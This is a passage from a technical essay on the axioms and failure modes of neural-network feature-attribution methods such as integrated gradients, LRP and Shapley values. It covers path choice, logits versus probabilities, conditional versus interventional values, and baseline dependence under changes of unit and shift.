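LRP's result depends on how it treats the constant −1, the bias. If LRP divides each unit's relevance among the unit's inputs only, it gives the same two attributions as DeepLIFT. If the bias also receives a share, the features get (3, −1) in both networks, but these add up to 2, while the output is 1.

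| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, no share for the bias | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, with a share for the bias | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, also fail on network $f$. They discard negative signals when propagating backward through a ReLU, so they always give $x_2$ zero attribution, even though raising $x_2$ from 0 to 2 at $x_1 = 3$ lowers the output from 2 to 0.

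Even a method that satisfies good axioms can violate them when applied layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi examine Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for each part of a network and combines them. For the product of three features that all go from 0 to 1, the credit Deep SHAP gives each feature depends on the order of multiplication. If the network first computes $x_1 x_2$ and then multiplies by $x_3$, Deep SHAP gives half the credit to $x_3$ and a quarter to each of the others. If the network starts with $x_2 x_3$, $x_1$ gets half. Baseline Shapley, applied to the whole function, gives each feature a third.

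Defenders of LRP reply that the layers are part of what an explanation should describe. But anyone who accepts the axiom still has to choose among the many methods that satisfy it.

### Paths from baseline to input

IG moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, but one can add up gradients along any other path. Let $\gamma(t)$ be a path that starts at the baseline when $t = 0$ and reaches the input when $t = 1$. The corresponding path method is

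$$A_i(f) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\, dt$$

The choice of path can completely change how credit is divided between features. For $f = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), a path that moves $x_1$ first gives $x_2$ all the credit, because $f$ stays at 0 until $x_2$ moves. Moving $x_2$ first gives $x_1$ all the credit instead. The straight line gives each feature one half, and the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ gives $x_1$ one third and $x_2$ two thirds.

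Every path method depends only on the function and satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that path methods are the only methods with these properties. They relied on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 about sharing the cost of a joint project. In that setting, $f$ is the cost, each feature is one participant's demand, and the attributions are what the participants pay.

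They then argued that IG, which uses the straight-line path, is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Suppose two features have equal values at the start and end of a path, but one is larger than the other for part of it. One can construct a function that treats the two features alike, equals $(x_i - a)(x_j - a)$ on that part of the path, where $a$ is their shared value where they diverge, and is constant elsewhere. The slope with respect to the smaller feature is larger, because it equals the factor containing the larger feature. The smaller feature therefore gets more credit, which violates symmetry.

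The theorem does not cover averages over several paths, as the paper acknowledges. Baseline Shapley, which averages over the $n!$ paths that switch one feature at a time, also satisfies all six axioms.

### Gaps in the theorems

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found a gap in the proof of completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues had assumed only that $f$ is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, which is not enough. Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. A simpler example is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which lacks a gradient only where $x_1 = x_2$. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on that line, so IG is undefined there. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, provided that the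 gradient exists at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks have such a limit, so for them the gap matters only when a path runs along a kink.

A bigger problem for the uniqueness claim is that symmetry preservation applies only when two features have equal input values and equal baseline values. In all other cases the path may bend freely. Lerma and Lucas added a bend that disappears when the values match, but a cruder rule for two features also works. It follows the straight line when the values match and otherwise moves $x_1$ first, then $x_2$. This rule and IG both satisfy all six axioms, but for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the rule gives all the credit to $x_2$ and IG gives it all to $x_1$.

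Lerma and Lucas called their own counterexample artificial and did not consider it a reason to abandon straight lines. Some researchers use other paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model in order to reduce noise in the heatmap, and includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced another error to the use of Friedman's theorem. The theorem assumes, as in cost-sharing problems, that higher demands never lower the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. It concerns weighted averages of monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. A network's output can fall when an input increases, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and non-monotone paths then satisfy the axioms too.

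For example, take $f = x_1 x_2$ again, and let the path overshoot from (0, 0) to (2, 0), go up to (2, 1) and return to (1, 1). The first step doesn't change the output. The second raises it by 2, which is attributed to $x_2$, and the third lowers it by 1, which is attributed to $x_1$. The attributions (−1, 2) add up to 1, as completeness requires. But $x_1$ gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output, and no average of monotone paths could produce that result.

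Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which prohibits negative attributions if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. For functions with continuous gradients, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. They extended the result to ReLU networks, except for paths that run along kinks. They conjectured that the original axioms allow only averages of path methods, including methods whose paths turn back.

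*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the claim that IG is unique by adding affine scale invariance, the axiom that a feature's unit and zero point should not matter. One can always choose units and zero points so that the baseline becomes (0, …, 0) and the input (1, …, 1), so the path must have the same shape for every problem. With these units, all the features have equal values, so symmetry applies to every pair and forces the path onto the diagonal. This proves that IG is unique among methods that use a single monotone path. Baseline Shapley is outside the theorem because it averages many paths, and the paper's main reason for preferring a single path is that it takes less computation.

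They also characterize IG by how it treats products of powers. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ with a zero baseline, IG divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, so $x_1$ gets 100/101 of it, while baseline Shapley gives each feature half. They think no single method is likely to be best for everything.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that the axioms are too restrictive. Completeness and dummy alone fix the attributions of any function of one feature, since that feature must get the whole change in the output. With linearity added, every such method gives

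$$A_i(f) = (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x_0)}{\partial x_i} + A_i(R)$$

Here $x_0$ is any point, and $R$ is $f$ minus its linear approximation at $x_0$. They prove that the last term is small when $f$ has little curvature and small changes to $f$ cause only small changes in the attributions. All such methods then give approximately gradient times input, with the input measured from the baseline.

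The axioms therefore leave little choice of explanation when a model is nearly linear, but much more when it is strongly curved, as the example of $x_1 x_2$ illustrates. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending their result to ReLU networks through smooth approximations. But a ReLU has a sharp bend, so a smooth curve must bend more and more sharply as it gets closer to the ReLU, and their upper bound on the last term then grows to infinity.

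### Logits or probabilities

Anyone who holds that only the function matters has to specify which function. The original and altered VGG19 networks produced the same probabilities but different logits. IG can give two such networks different attributions for the logits without violating implementation invariance, because the logits are different functions.

Suppose a network has two classes with logits $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$. Adding $g(x) = 10x_2$ to both logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged but changes the gradient of $z_1$ from (1, 0) to (1, 10). $x_2$ now seems to be the main evidence for class 1, even though increasing $x_2$ lowers the probability of that class.

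Training does not correct such a shift. Lerma and Lucas point out that the training error depends only on the probabilities, so no error signal passes back through the connection they added to VGG19. Had they trained the altered network from scratch with the same starting weights, it would have ended with the same trained weights as the original. A shift could therefore arise by accident. They distinguish this from a network that recognizes horses by a watermark in the photographs, where a heatmap highlighting the watermark is correct and exposes a problem with the model. Their altered heatmaps give no information about how the model classifies images.

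In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why a logit's gradient usually looks sensible even if it can be anything. One can read $e^{z_c}$ as proportional to the joint probability of a picture and class $c$. The differences between logits then describe which class fits the picture best, and the part they share describes how typical the picture is. A logit's gradient mixes the two, and it may look sensible because the network has learned what typical pictures look like.

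To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained several versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In one version they brought this implicit model of pictures closer to the real distribution, which lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. They then replaced the pixels that the gradients ranked as least relevant and measured the effect on accuracy. The adjusted network's gradients identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. Good performance on this test is therefore weak evidence that a gradient describes the network it came from. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against explaining individual logits and against using changes in logits to evaluate heatmaps.

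One remedy is to explain the probability $y_c$, whose gradient contains only differences between logit gradients:

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i} = y_c \sum_{k \neq c} y_k \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

Any shared function cancels in the brackets. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that Grad-CAM's heatmaps follow the same formula before the step that removes negative values. A region that counts towards several classes therefore partly cancels out. But the gradient shrinks when the network is confident. If $y_c$ is 0.999, the weights in front of the brackets add up to about 0.001.

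In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest that Grad-CAM may work better with logits, despite the risk, and IG with probabilities. IG also collects gradients at points where the network is not yet confident, so it loses less of the gradient. They mention the logarithm of the probability as a third option. Its gradient is the one above without the leading $y_c$, which helps when the network gives a class a low probability but not when that probability is close to 1.

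Explaining the difference between two logits avoids both problems. Since $z_c - z_k = \log(y_c / y_k)$, the difference depends only on the probabilities, and its gradient has no factor that shrinks as confidence grows. In the two-class example, the gradient is (1, −1) both before and after the shift. However, one must choose a class $k$ for comparison.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests accuracy on models that react to a planted trigger, so the part of the image that matters is known. Grad-CAM and similar methods did better with probabilities and integration-based methods did better with logits, the opposite of what Lerma and Lucas suggested. But the benchmark doesn't shift the logits, so it cannot detect a vulnerability that appears only when someone does, and a method that locates triggers well may still be easy to manipulate.

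### Models that agree approximately or only on real data

Implementation invariance applies to networks that agree exactly on every input, which networks from separate training runs hardly ever do. If the axiom is meant to keep accidents of training from affecting attributions, a similar requirement is natural for networks that agree approximately, or that agree on all the inputs that occur in practice.

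Two functions can have nearly the same values everywhere and still have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency term, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to a model's training error. This changes the error by at most $\epsilon$, but it can change the gradient by as much as $m\epsilon$, which grows without limit as $m$ increases.

Integrated gradients (IG) can also change greatly when a function's outputs barely change. Adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,(x_1 - x_2))$ to any function of two features changes no output by more than 0.001. But from (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG follows the line $x_1 = x_2$, where this added ripple has a constant slope of 10 in $x_1$ and −10 in $x_2$. The attributions therefore change by 10 and −10, and completeness still holds because these changes cancel. Baseline Shapley uses only the outputs at the four corners, so its attributions change by at most 0.001.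 Training is unlikely to produce exactly this ripple, but none of the axioms prevents IG from being this sensitive.

Requiring equal attributions for models that agree on all real data contradicts the dummy and completeness axioms. Suppose two features are equal in every case that occurs, such as the readings of two thermometers in the same room. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ then agree on all real data, so they must get equal attributions. By dummy, $x_2$ gets zero in the first model and $x_1$ gets zero in the second, so both features get zero in both models. But with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), completeness requires the attributions in each model to add up to 1.

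We have to give up at least one of the three requirements. A long dispute about Shapley values stems from the choice between the dummy requirement and agreement on data.

### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

Baseline Shapley replaces a missing feature with a single baseline value. Other versions average over many values, and researchers disagree about which to include. Let $S$ be the set of features that keep their actual values. The conditional version defines $v(S)$ as the average output over the real cases that share these values. The interventional version fixes these values and averages the output over draws of the other features from their overall distribution, even if the resulting combinations never occur.

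Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with $f = x_1$, where the two features are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. For the input (1, 1), the average output with no features switched on is ½. In the conditional version, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ implies that $x_1 = 1$, so the average rises to 1. Feature $x_2$ therefore adds ½ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, and the average of the two gives it an attribution of ¼. In the interventional version, setting $x_2$ to 1 doesn't change the distribution of $x_1$, so $x_2$ gets zero. The same calculation for $f = x_2$ completes the table.

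| Model | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | (¼, ¼) | (½, 0) |
| $f = x_2$ | (¼, ¼) | (0, ½) |

In general, conditional values average the model's output over real cases only, so models that agree on all real data always get equal attributions. However, features the model does not use can receive nonzero attributions. Interventional values satisfy the dummy axiom, which gives unused features zero attribution, but they depend on outputs for combinations that never occur, such as $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$.

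Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version with a causal argument. They distinguish a property of the world from the number entered into the program to represent it. The properties may be related in complicated ways, but the numbers cause the output, and each can be changed separately. To measure a number's effect, one should therefore set it and leave the others unchanged. They criticize how SHAP, a popular software package, was justified. Its designers appealed to conditional averages but computed interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional averages are what SHAP should compute, so approximating the conditional averages more accurately would make the package worse.

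Sundararajan and Najmi found this effect in practice. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional values also credited the other seven. Someone checking a model for discrimination could conclude from such attributions that it uses a protected characteristic when it does not. Sundararajan and Najmi also found that conditional values are hard to estimate. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, every feature gets the same attribution, whatever the model does. Analysts can treat similar patients as matches, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

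Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version is right for some purposes. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. They consider this useful because a model may rely on a sensitive characteristic indirectly, through features that correlate with it.

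In another experiment, they imagined loan applicants who want to lower their predicted risk of default. Each applicant changed up to ten features to their average values, in order of attribution. The interventional order lowered the predicted risk much more. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the interventional attribution $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly how much the score falls when feature $i$ moves to its average.

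Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they spread credit to genes the lasso had dropped. But interventional values also improved when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads coefficients over correlated genes. A researcher who wants to learn about biology can therefore change the model instead of the attribution method.

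Both versions have drawbacks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional values require a further model of how the features depend on each other, while interventional values rely on outputs for inputs unlike any in the training data, where the model's behaviour may be arbitrary. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. The choice between the versions remains disputed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares both on four prediction tasks with US census data, and Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in a Shapley-based attribution.

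The argument from training does not settle which version fits the view that only the function matters. Whether a network learns to use $x_1$ or $x_2$ may depend on its random starting weights, just as its internal arrangement may. If accidents of training should never affect an attribution, both models should get (¼, ¼), and the dummy axiom must be dropped. But internal differences between networks that agree on every input never change a prediction, whereas the choice between $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ does as soon as one of the thermometers breaks. An engineer deciding which thermometer to replace first needs attributions that distinguish the two models.

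## The view that shifts, changes of unit and sign flips should not matter

Implementation invariance does not cover a change of units. A model that takes temperatures in Fahrenheit and one that takes them in Celsius are different functions of their input numbers, even if they give the same output for every actual temperature. Someone could therefore accept the axiom and still accept attributions that depend on the temperature scale. The second view holds that attributions should stay the same under three changes to a feature's encoding: adding a constant (a shift), changing its unit, and reversing its direction (a sign flip). The argument is that whoever prepares the data makes these choices, usually for convenience, and no prediction depends on them, so a feature's credit should not depend on them either.

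Developers often subtract an average from each feature and divide by a standard deviation before training, which is a shift followed by a change of unit. For example, *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) used networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from −0.42 to 2.82. Black is −0.42 in this encoding, so zero is a dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white. A baseline of zeros is therefore a dark grey picture, whereas it would be black if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

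### The temperature model in other units

The model $f(C, H) = 0.5\,C + H$ gives 5 for the input $C = 2$ °C, $H = 4$. In Fahrenheit the same temperature is 35.6, and the model has to become

$$g(F, H) = \frac{F - 32}{3.6} + H$$

to give the same output. The table lists the attribution of the temperature in five encodings. The encoding of $H$ does not change, so $H$ always gets 1 from the gradient and 4 from the other methods. A fixed-number baseline keeps the same numbers, here zeros, when the encoding changes, while a transported baseline always stands for 0 °C. Baseline Shapley agrees with IG throughout because the model is linear.

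| Encoding of the temperature | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input | IG, fixed-number zero | IG, transported baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees Celsius | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 (from 0) |
| Degrees Fahrenheit | 35.6 | 0.28 | 9.89 | 9.89 | 1 (from 32) |
| Kelvin | 275.15 | 0.5 | 137.6 | 137.6 | 1 (from 273.15) |
| Tens of degrees Celsius | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 (from 0) |
| Degrees below freezing, $s = -C$ | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 (from 0) |

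In Fahrenheit, gradient times input and IG with a fixed-number zero both rank the temperature above $H$. IG does so because its baseline is now 0 °F, or about −17.8 °C. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the change, because the attributions add up to 13.89, the difference between the output of 5 and the output of −8.89 at the new baseline. They are correct for a comparison with a much colder day. If the baseline is also converted, to 32 °F, the temperature's attribution is 1, as before.

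The gradient has the opposite weakness, since it depends on the scale's unit and direction but not on its zero point. Gradient times input doesn't depend on the unit or direction, because the change in the input's value cancels the change in the slope.

Using a scale with a true zero makes the result of gradient times input reproducible, but it doesn't make the comparison behind it useful. Everyone who uses kelvins will get 137.6, because they all measure from absolute zero. That is more than 34 times the credit of $H$, because it compares a chilly day with a temperature of −273 °C.

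### Which methods pass

Let $u = cx + d$ be the new encoding of a feature $x$, with $c \neq 0$, and let $g$ be the adjusted model. By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ with respect to $u$ is the slope of $f$ with respect to $x$, divided by $c$. This gives a short proof for each cell of the following table. For LRP, $w$ is a first-layer weight, and each feature's share of a unit's relevance is proportional to $wx$.

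| Method | Shift, $u = x + d$ | Change of unit, $u = cx$ with $c > 0$ | Sign flip, $u = -x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same: adding a constant leaves slopes alone | Changes: slope ÷ $c$ | Changes sign: slope × (−1) |
| Gradient times input | Changes: the slope now multiplies $x + d$ | Same: value × $c$, slope ÷ $c$ | Same: value and slope both change sign |
| LRP | Changes: $wx$ becomes $w(x + d)$ | Same: $(w/c)(cx) = wx$ | Same: $(-w)(-x) = wx$ |
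| IG or baseline Shapley, fixed-number zero | Changes: zero now stands for the old value $-d$ | Same: zero still stands for the old zero | Same: zero still stands for the old zero |
| IG, transported baseline | Same: distance and slopes stay the same | Same: distance × $c$, slopes ÷ $c$ | Same: distance and slopes both change sign |
| Baseline Shapley, transported baseline | Same: every mixture of old and new values keeps its output | Same: as for a shift | Same: as for a shift |

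"Changes" means that the attribution can change, since a feature with a slope of zero everywhere gets zero in any encoding.

The gradient supports claims about how fast the output changes with a feature, provided they state the feature's unit and direction, but it can rank features only if they share a unit. Pixels share one, so if an engineer recodes their brightness from 0–1 to 0–255, every gradient becomes 255 times smaller and the heatmap keeps its pattern. Temperature and blood pressure are measured in different units, so a ranking of their gradients depends mostly on which units someone chose.

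This is a reason not to use the gradient as a measure of credit, but it's not a defect in the gradient as a rate. In this model, a change of ten degrees should have ten times the effect of a change of one degree, and getting colder should have the opposite effect of getting warmer. The gradient is equivariant under changes of unit and sign, like the heatmap that shifts with its image, and a rate that stayed at 0.5 in every unit would be wrong.

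Gradient times input and LRP scores can be read as credit if zero is meaningful for each feature and the encoding preserves it. Drug dose is such a feature, because zero means no drug whether the dose is measured in milligrams or grams. If preprocessing subtracts the average dose, zero no longer means no drug, and gradient times input implicitly compares each patient's dose with the average dose.

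With a transported baseline, IG and baseline Shapley can be used to assign credit in any of these encodings. However, the sign of a feature's credit doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. In the example, temperature gets a credit of −1 at −2 °C, although warming would still raise the output. The gradient shows the effect of warming.

### A shift that the network cancels

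In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested shifts on a real network. They proposed an axiom called input invariance, which requires an explanation to respond to a transformation of the input in the same way the model does. If a transformation does not change the predictions, it should not change the heatmap.

Their construction changes only the constants in the first layer. A unit in that layer computes $w^T x + b$, the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias. Suppose every input $x$ becomes $x + m$, where $m$ is a fixed list of numbers. The second network keeps all the weights of the first but uses the bias

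$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m$$

so that the shift cancels:

$$w^T (x + m) + b_2 = w^T x + w^T m + b_1 - w^T m = w^T x + b_1$$

All later layers receive the same activations as before, so the two networks give the same outputs and have the same gradients with respect to the input. In the Fahrenheit model, the constant −32/3.6 likewise cancels the shift in the input.

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using pixel values from 0 to 1. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values run from −1 to 0. Both networks reach 98.3% accuracy. MNIST digits are white on black, so zero stands for black in the first encoding and for white in the second. Gradient times input therefore always gives zero attribution to black pixels in the first network and to fully white pixels in the second.

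The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet, a method for finding the input patterns that activate a network's units, each produced identical heatmaps for the two networks. These methods depend on the weights, which the two networks share. Kindermans and colleagues add that the methods would not pass if the weights differed. The temperature model is an example, because changing the unit changes the weight on the temperature and therefore the gradient.

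Gradient times input gave different heatmaps for the two networks, and so did IG with a baseline of zeros. IG gave the same heatmap for both when the baseline was a black image, made by filling the whole picture with the smallest pixel value in the data. Deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP, works backwards through the layers and measures each unit's inputs from a reference called the root point. With a root point of zero it is equivalent to LRP, and it failed the test. SmoothGrad, which averages a method's heatmaps over many noisy copies of the input, passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

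Deep Taylor decomposition passed with root points from PatternAttribution, which estimates them from the data. In the simplest case, a linear unit with output $y$, PatternAttribution gives input $i$ a share of

$$w_i a_i = \frac{w_i \,\text{cov}(x_i, y)}{\sum_j w_j \,\text{cov}(x_j, y)}$$

where the covariance measures how strongly $x_i$ and $y$ vary together. Adding a constant to $x_i$ does not change its covariance with $y$. Multiplying $x_i$ by $c$ multiplies the covariance by $c$ and divides the weight by $c$, so a linear unit's shares also survive changes of unit and sign flips. The price is that the attribution depends on the data as well as on the model. If two hospitals use the same network but have patients whose features vary together differently, they can get different attributions for the same patient.

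The black baseline passed only because the shift was the same for every pixel. In another test, Kindermans and colleagues used a picture of checkered boxes as $m$, and the second network again cancelled the shift. The baseline made from the smallest pixel value was still a uniform picture, but a black image in the new encoding contains the checkers. The difference between input and baseline therefore contained the checkers too, and they appeared in the heatmaps. Every IG baseline failed this test, as did gradient times input and LRP, while PatternAttribution passed. With a shift computed for one digit, Kindermans and colleagues could also make most of the attribution heatmaps show a drawing they had chosen beforehand.

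A checkerboard in a heatmap is easy to notice, but Kindermans and colleagues worry more about sound and text, where people can't inspect an attribution at a glance. They note that many of the methods would have passed if someone had first normalized the data to undo the shift, but they consider this a fix for individual cases and call for research into generally reliable reference points. They also say that their tests cover only one kind of transformation, so a method that passed may still fail on others. The gradient, for example, handles shifts well but changes of unit badly.

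### Moving the baseline along with the input

A natural reply is that these tests do not show a fault in IG, because the experimenters changed the question by not shifting the baseline with the data. Tan argues this for the zero baseline, and considers it unfair that the black baseline moves with the data while the zero baseline stays fixed. When Tan repeated the test with a shift of 0.5 for every pixel and moved the zero baseline by the same amount, the explanation did not change.

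IG's formula guarantees this for every shift. Let $g(u) = f(u - m)$ be the network that cancels the shift $m$. If the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$ both move by $m$, the distance between them stays the same, and so does the slope at each point of the path:

$$(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$$

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial u_i}\big(x' + m + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

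Nothing here requires $m$ to be uniform, so the checkered shift is harmless too if the baseline receives the same checkers.

Tan nevertheless reports that a cross-shaped shift changed the explanation even when the zero baseline moved with the input, and argues that the shifted network is an entirely new model with no matching path. This cannot be right if the network really cancels the cross. Tan considers how uncertain the network is on uniform pictures, whose pixels all have the same value. The matching path starts from the transported zero baseline, which is a picture of a cross and so is not among them. If the heatmap changed in practice, the correction to either the baseline or the network must not have matched the shift. Such a mismatch is easy to introduce in convolutional networks because they use the same bias at every position in the image. Biases alone therefore can't cancel a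 cross, and the engineer has to add a first step that subtracts it.

The reply therefore answers the objection to IG whenever someone knows which state of the world the baseline represents. It also suggests a repair for gradient times input, which has no explicit baseline to move. Multiplying the gradient by $x - x'$ instead of $x$ makes it pass all three tests.

The reply is less successful when a rule picks the baseline from the numbers. The black image of Kindermans and colleagues came from such a rule. For attributions to stay the same, the rule has to be equivariant. If $r(X)$ is the baseline that it picks for the data $X$, and $T$ is the re-encoding, then

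$$r(TX) = T\,r(X)$$

The baseline for the re-encoded data must be the old baseline, re-encoded. Common rules differ in which changes they can follow.

| Rule for the baseline | Same shift for all features | Different shifts | Different changes of unit | Sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest value in all the data, used for every feature | Yes | No | No | No |
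| Each feature's own smallest value | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each feature's own average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Using each pixel's own minimum as the baseline is enough to pass the checkered test. But both rules based on minimums fail if the digits are stored as negatives, with high numbers for dark pixels, because the smallest value then stands for white instead of black. IG gives no credit to a pixel that equals its baseline, so it ignores the black background before the flip and the white strokes after it, although the network's predictions are the same. The average adjusts correctly to all four changes, but not to a nonlinear re-encoding such as a logarithm.

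Tan proposes another rule, which is to use the input that makes the network's predicted probabilities as even as possible. Because this rule depends only on the network's outputs, its solution, if unique, changes to match any re-encoding of the inputs. But in practice Tan searches for it by gradient ascent, and the gradient depends on the units, so the search may end at a different picture in a different encoding. Tan also uses a simplified version that considers only uniform pictures, and this version cannot adjust to a shift that adds a checkered pattern.

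A rule for choosing a baseline may adjust correctly to every shift, change of unit and sign flip and still choose a poor baseline. The average temperature, for example, is the same whether it is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but whether to compare today with an average day depends on what one wants to know.

### Affine scale invariance

Affine scale invariance makes the transported baseline part of the axiom. In the version of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, let $T$ replace one feature $x_i$ by $c x_i + d$, where $c$ is any number except zero, and leave the other features alone. An attribution method $A$ must then satisfy

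$$A(x, x', f) = A\big(T(x),\, T(x'),\, f \circ T^{-1}\big)$$

The function $f \circ T^{-1}$ first converts the feature back to its old encoding and then applies the old model. In the example, the attributions for the input (2, 4) and baseline (0, 0) in Celsius must equal those for (35.6, 4) and (32, 0) in Fahrenheit. Applying the axiom to each feature in turn covers changes to all of them. The axiom also covers sign flips, because $c$ can be negative.

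Sign flips are useful in proofs. Sundararajan and Najmi use them to turn attribution into a cost-sharing problem, where demands can't be negative. They shift each feature so that its baseline is zero, then flip the sign of any that are now negative. A temperature two degrees below its baseline becomes a demand of 2.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both affine scale invariance and symmetry preservation. Their theorem covers analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point, and feed-forward networks with finitely many units that combine analytic layers with ReLUs, including networks with softmax, max and residual layers. It also requires IG to exist for the given input and baseline, which excludes straight paths that run along a kink. The theorem does not cover decision trees because their outputs jump between values.

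Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example of another symmetry-preserving path shows what affine scale invariance adds. On this path, each feature moves as

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\, t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

If two features have the same input value and the same baseline value, they move together, so the method preserves symmetry. But each feature's exponent depends on its unit. For $f = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both exponents are 1 and each feature gets half the credit. If we measure $x_1$ in units twice as large, its new value $u_1$ is ½ and the function becomes $2 u_1 x_2$. The exponent for $u_1$ falls to ¼, so it moves early, while $x_2$ is still small. As a result, $u_1$ gets 1/5 of the credit and $x_2$ gets 4/5. Affine scale invariance excludes this path because a change of unit should not move credit from one feature to the other.

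However, IG and baseline Shapley both satisfy the axiom, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Sundararajan and Najmi compare them on $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), where the output is 216. IG gives (180, 36) and baseline Shapley gives (170, 46), and each method would give the same result in any other units. IG's shares are in the ratio 5 to 1, like the inputs, because IG satisfies another axiom, called proportionality. If the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, this axiom requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value.

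Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show, without assuming a path, that IG is the only method on the same class of functions that satisfies proportionality together with linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance. They concede that proportionality seems more sensible for costs than for models. If several people invest in a project and the return depends only on the total, it is fair to pay each in proportion to the amount invested. Those investments are all in dollars, but a model's inputs may be a temperature and a blood pressure, whose sum has no meaning until someone fixes both units.

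Sundararajan and Najmi give a corresponding result for baseline Shapley. They replace proportionality with demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its attribution. They argue that baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance. They also note that conditional Shapley values satisfy affine scale invariance.

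## The view that the baseline is part of the question

A transported baseline keeps attributions the same because it represents the same state of the world in every encoding. A baseline that represents a different state usually changes them. On the third view, it should, because an attribution is the answer to a contrastive question: why did the model give this output rather than the output it gives at the baseline? Changing the baseline changes the question, so a different answer doesn't mean that the method failed.

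Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a review of explanation methods for weather and climate models. They point out that dividing a prediction among its inputs always requires a reference. Only the plain gradient needs none, because it is a rate of change. One of their examples is an experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues (2023), in which a network predicted the global average from a map of one year's temperatures. The researchers explained its predictions using three baselines.

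| Baseline | Question | What the attributions highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Why 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C? | The tropics and subtropics |
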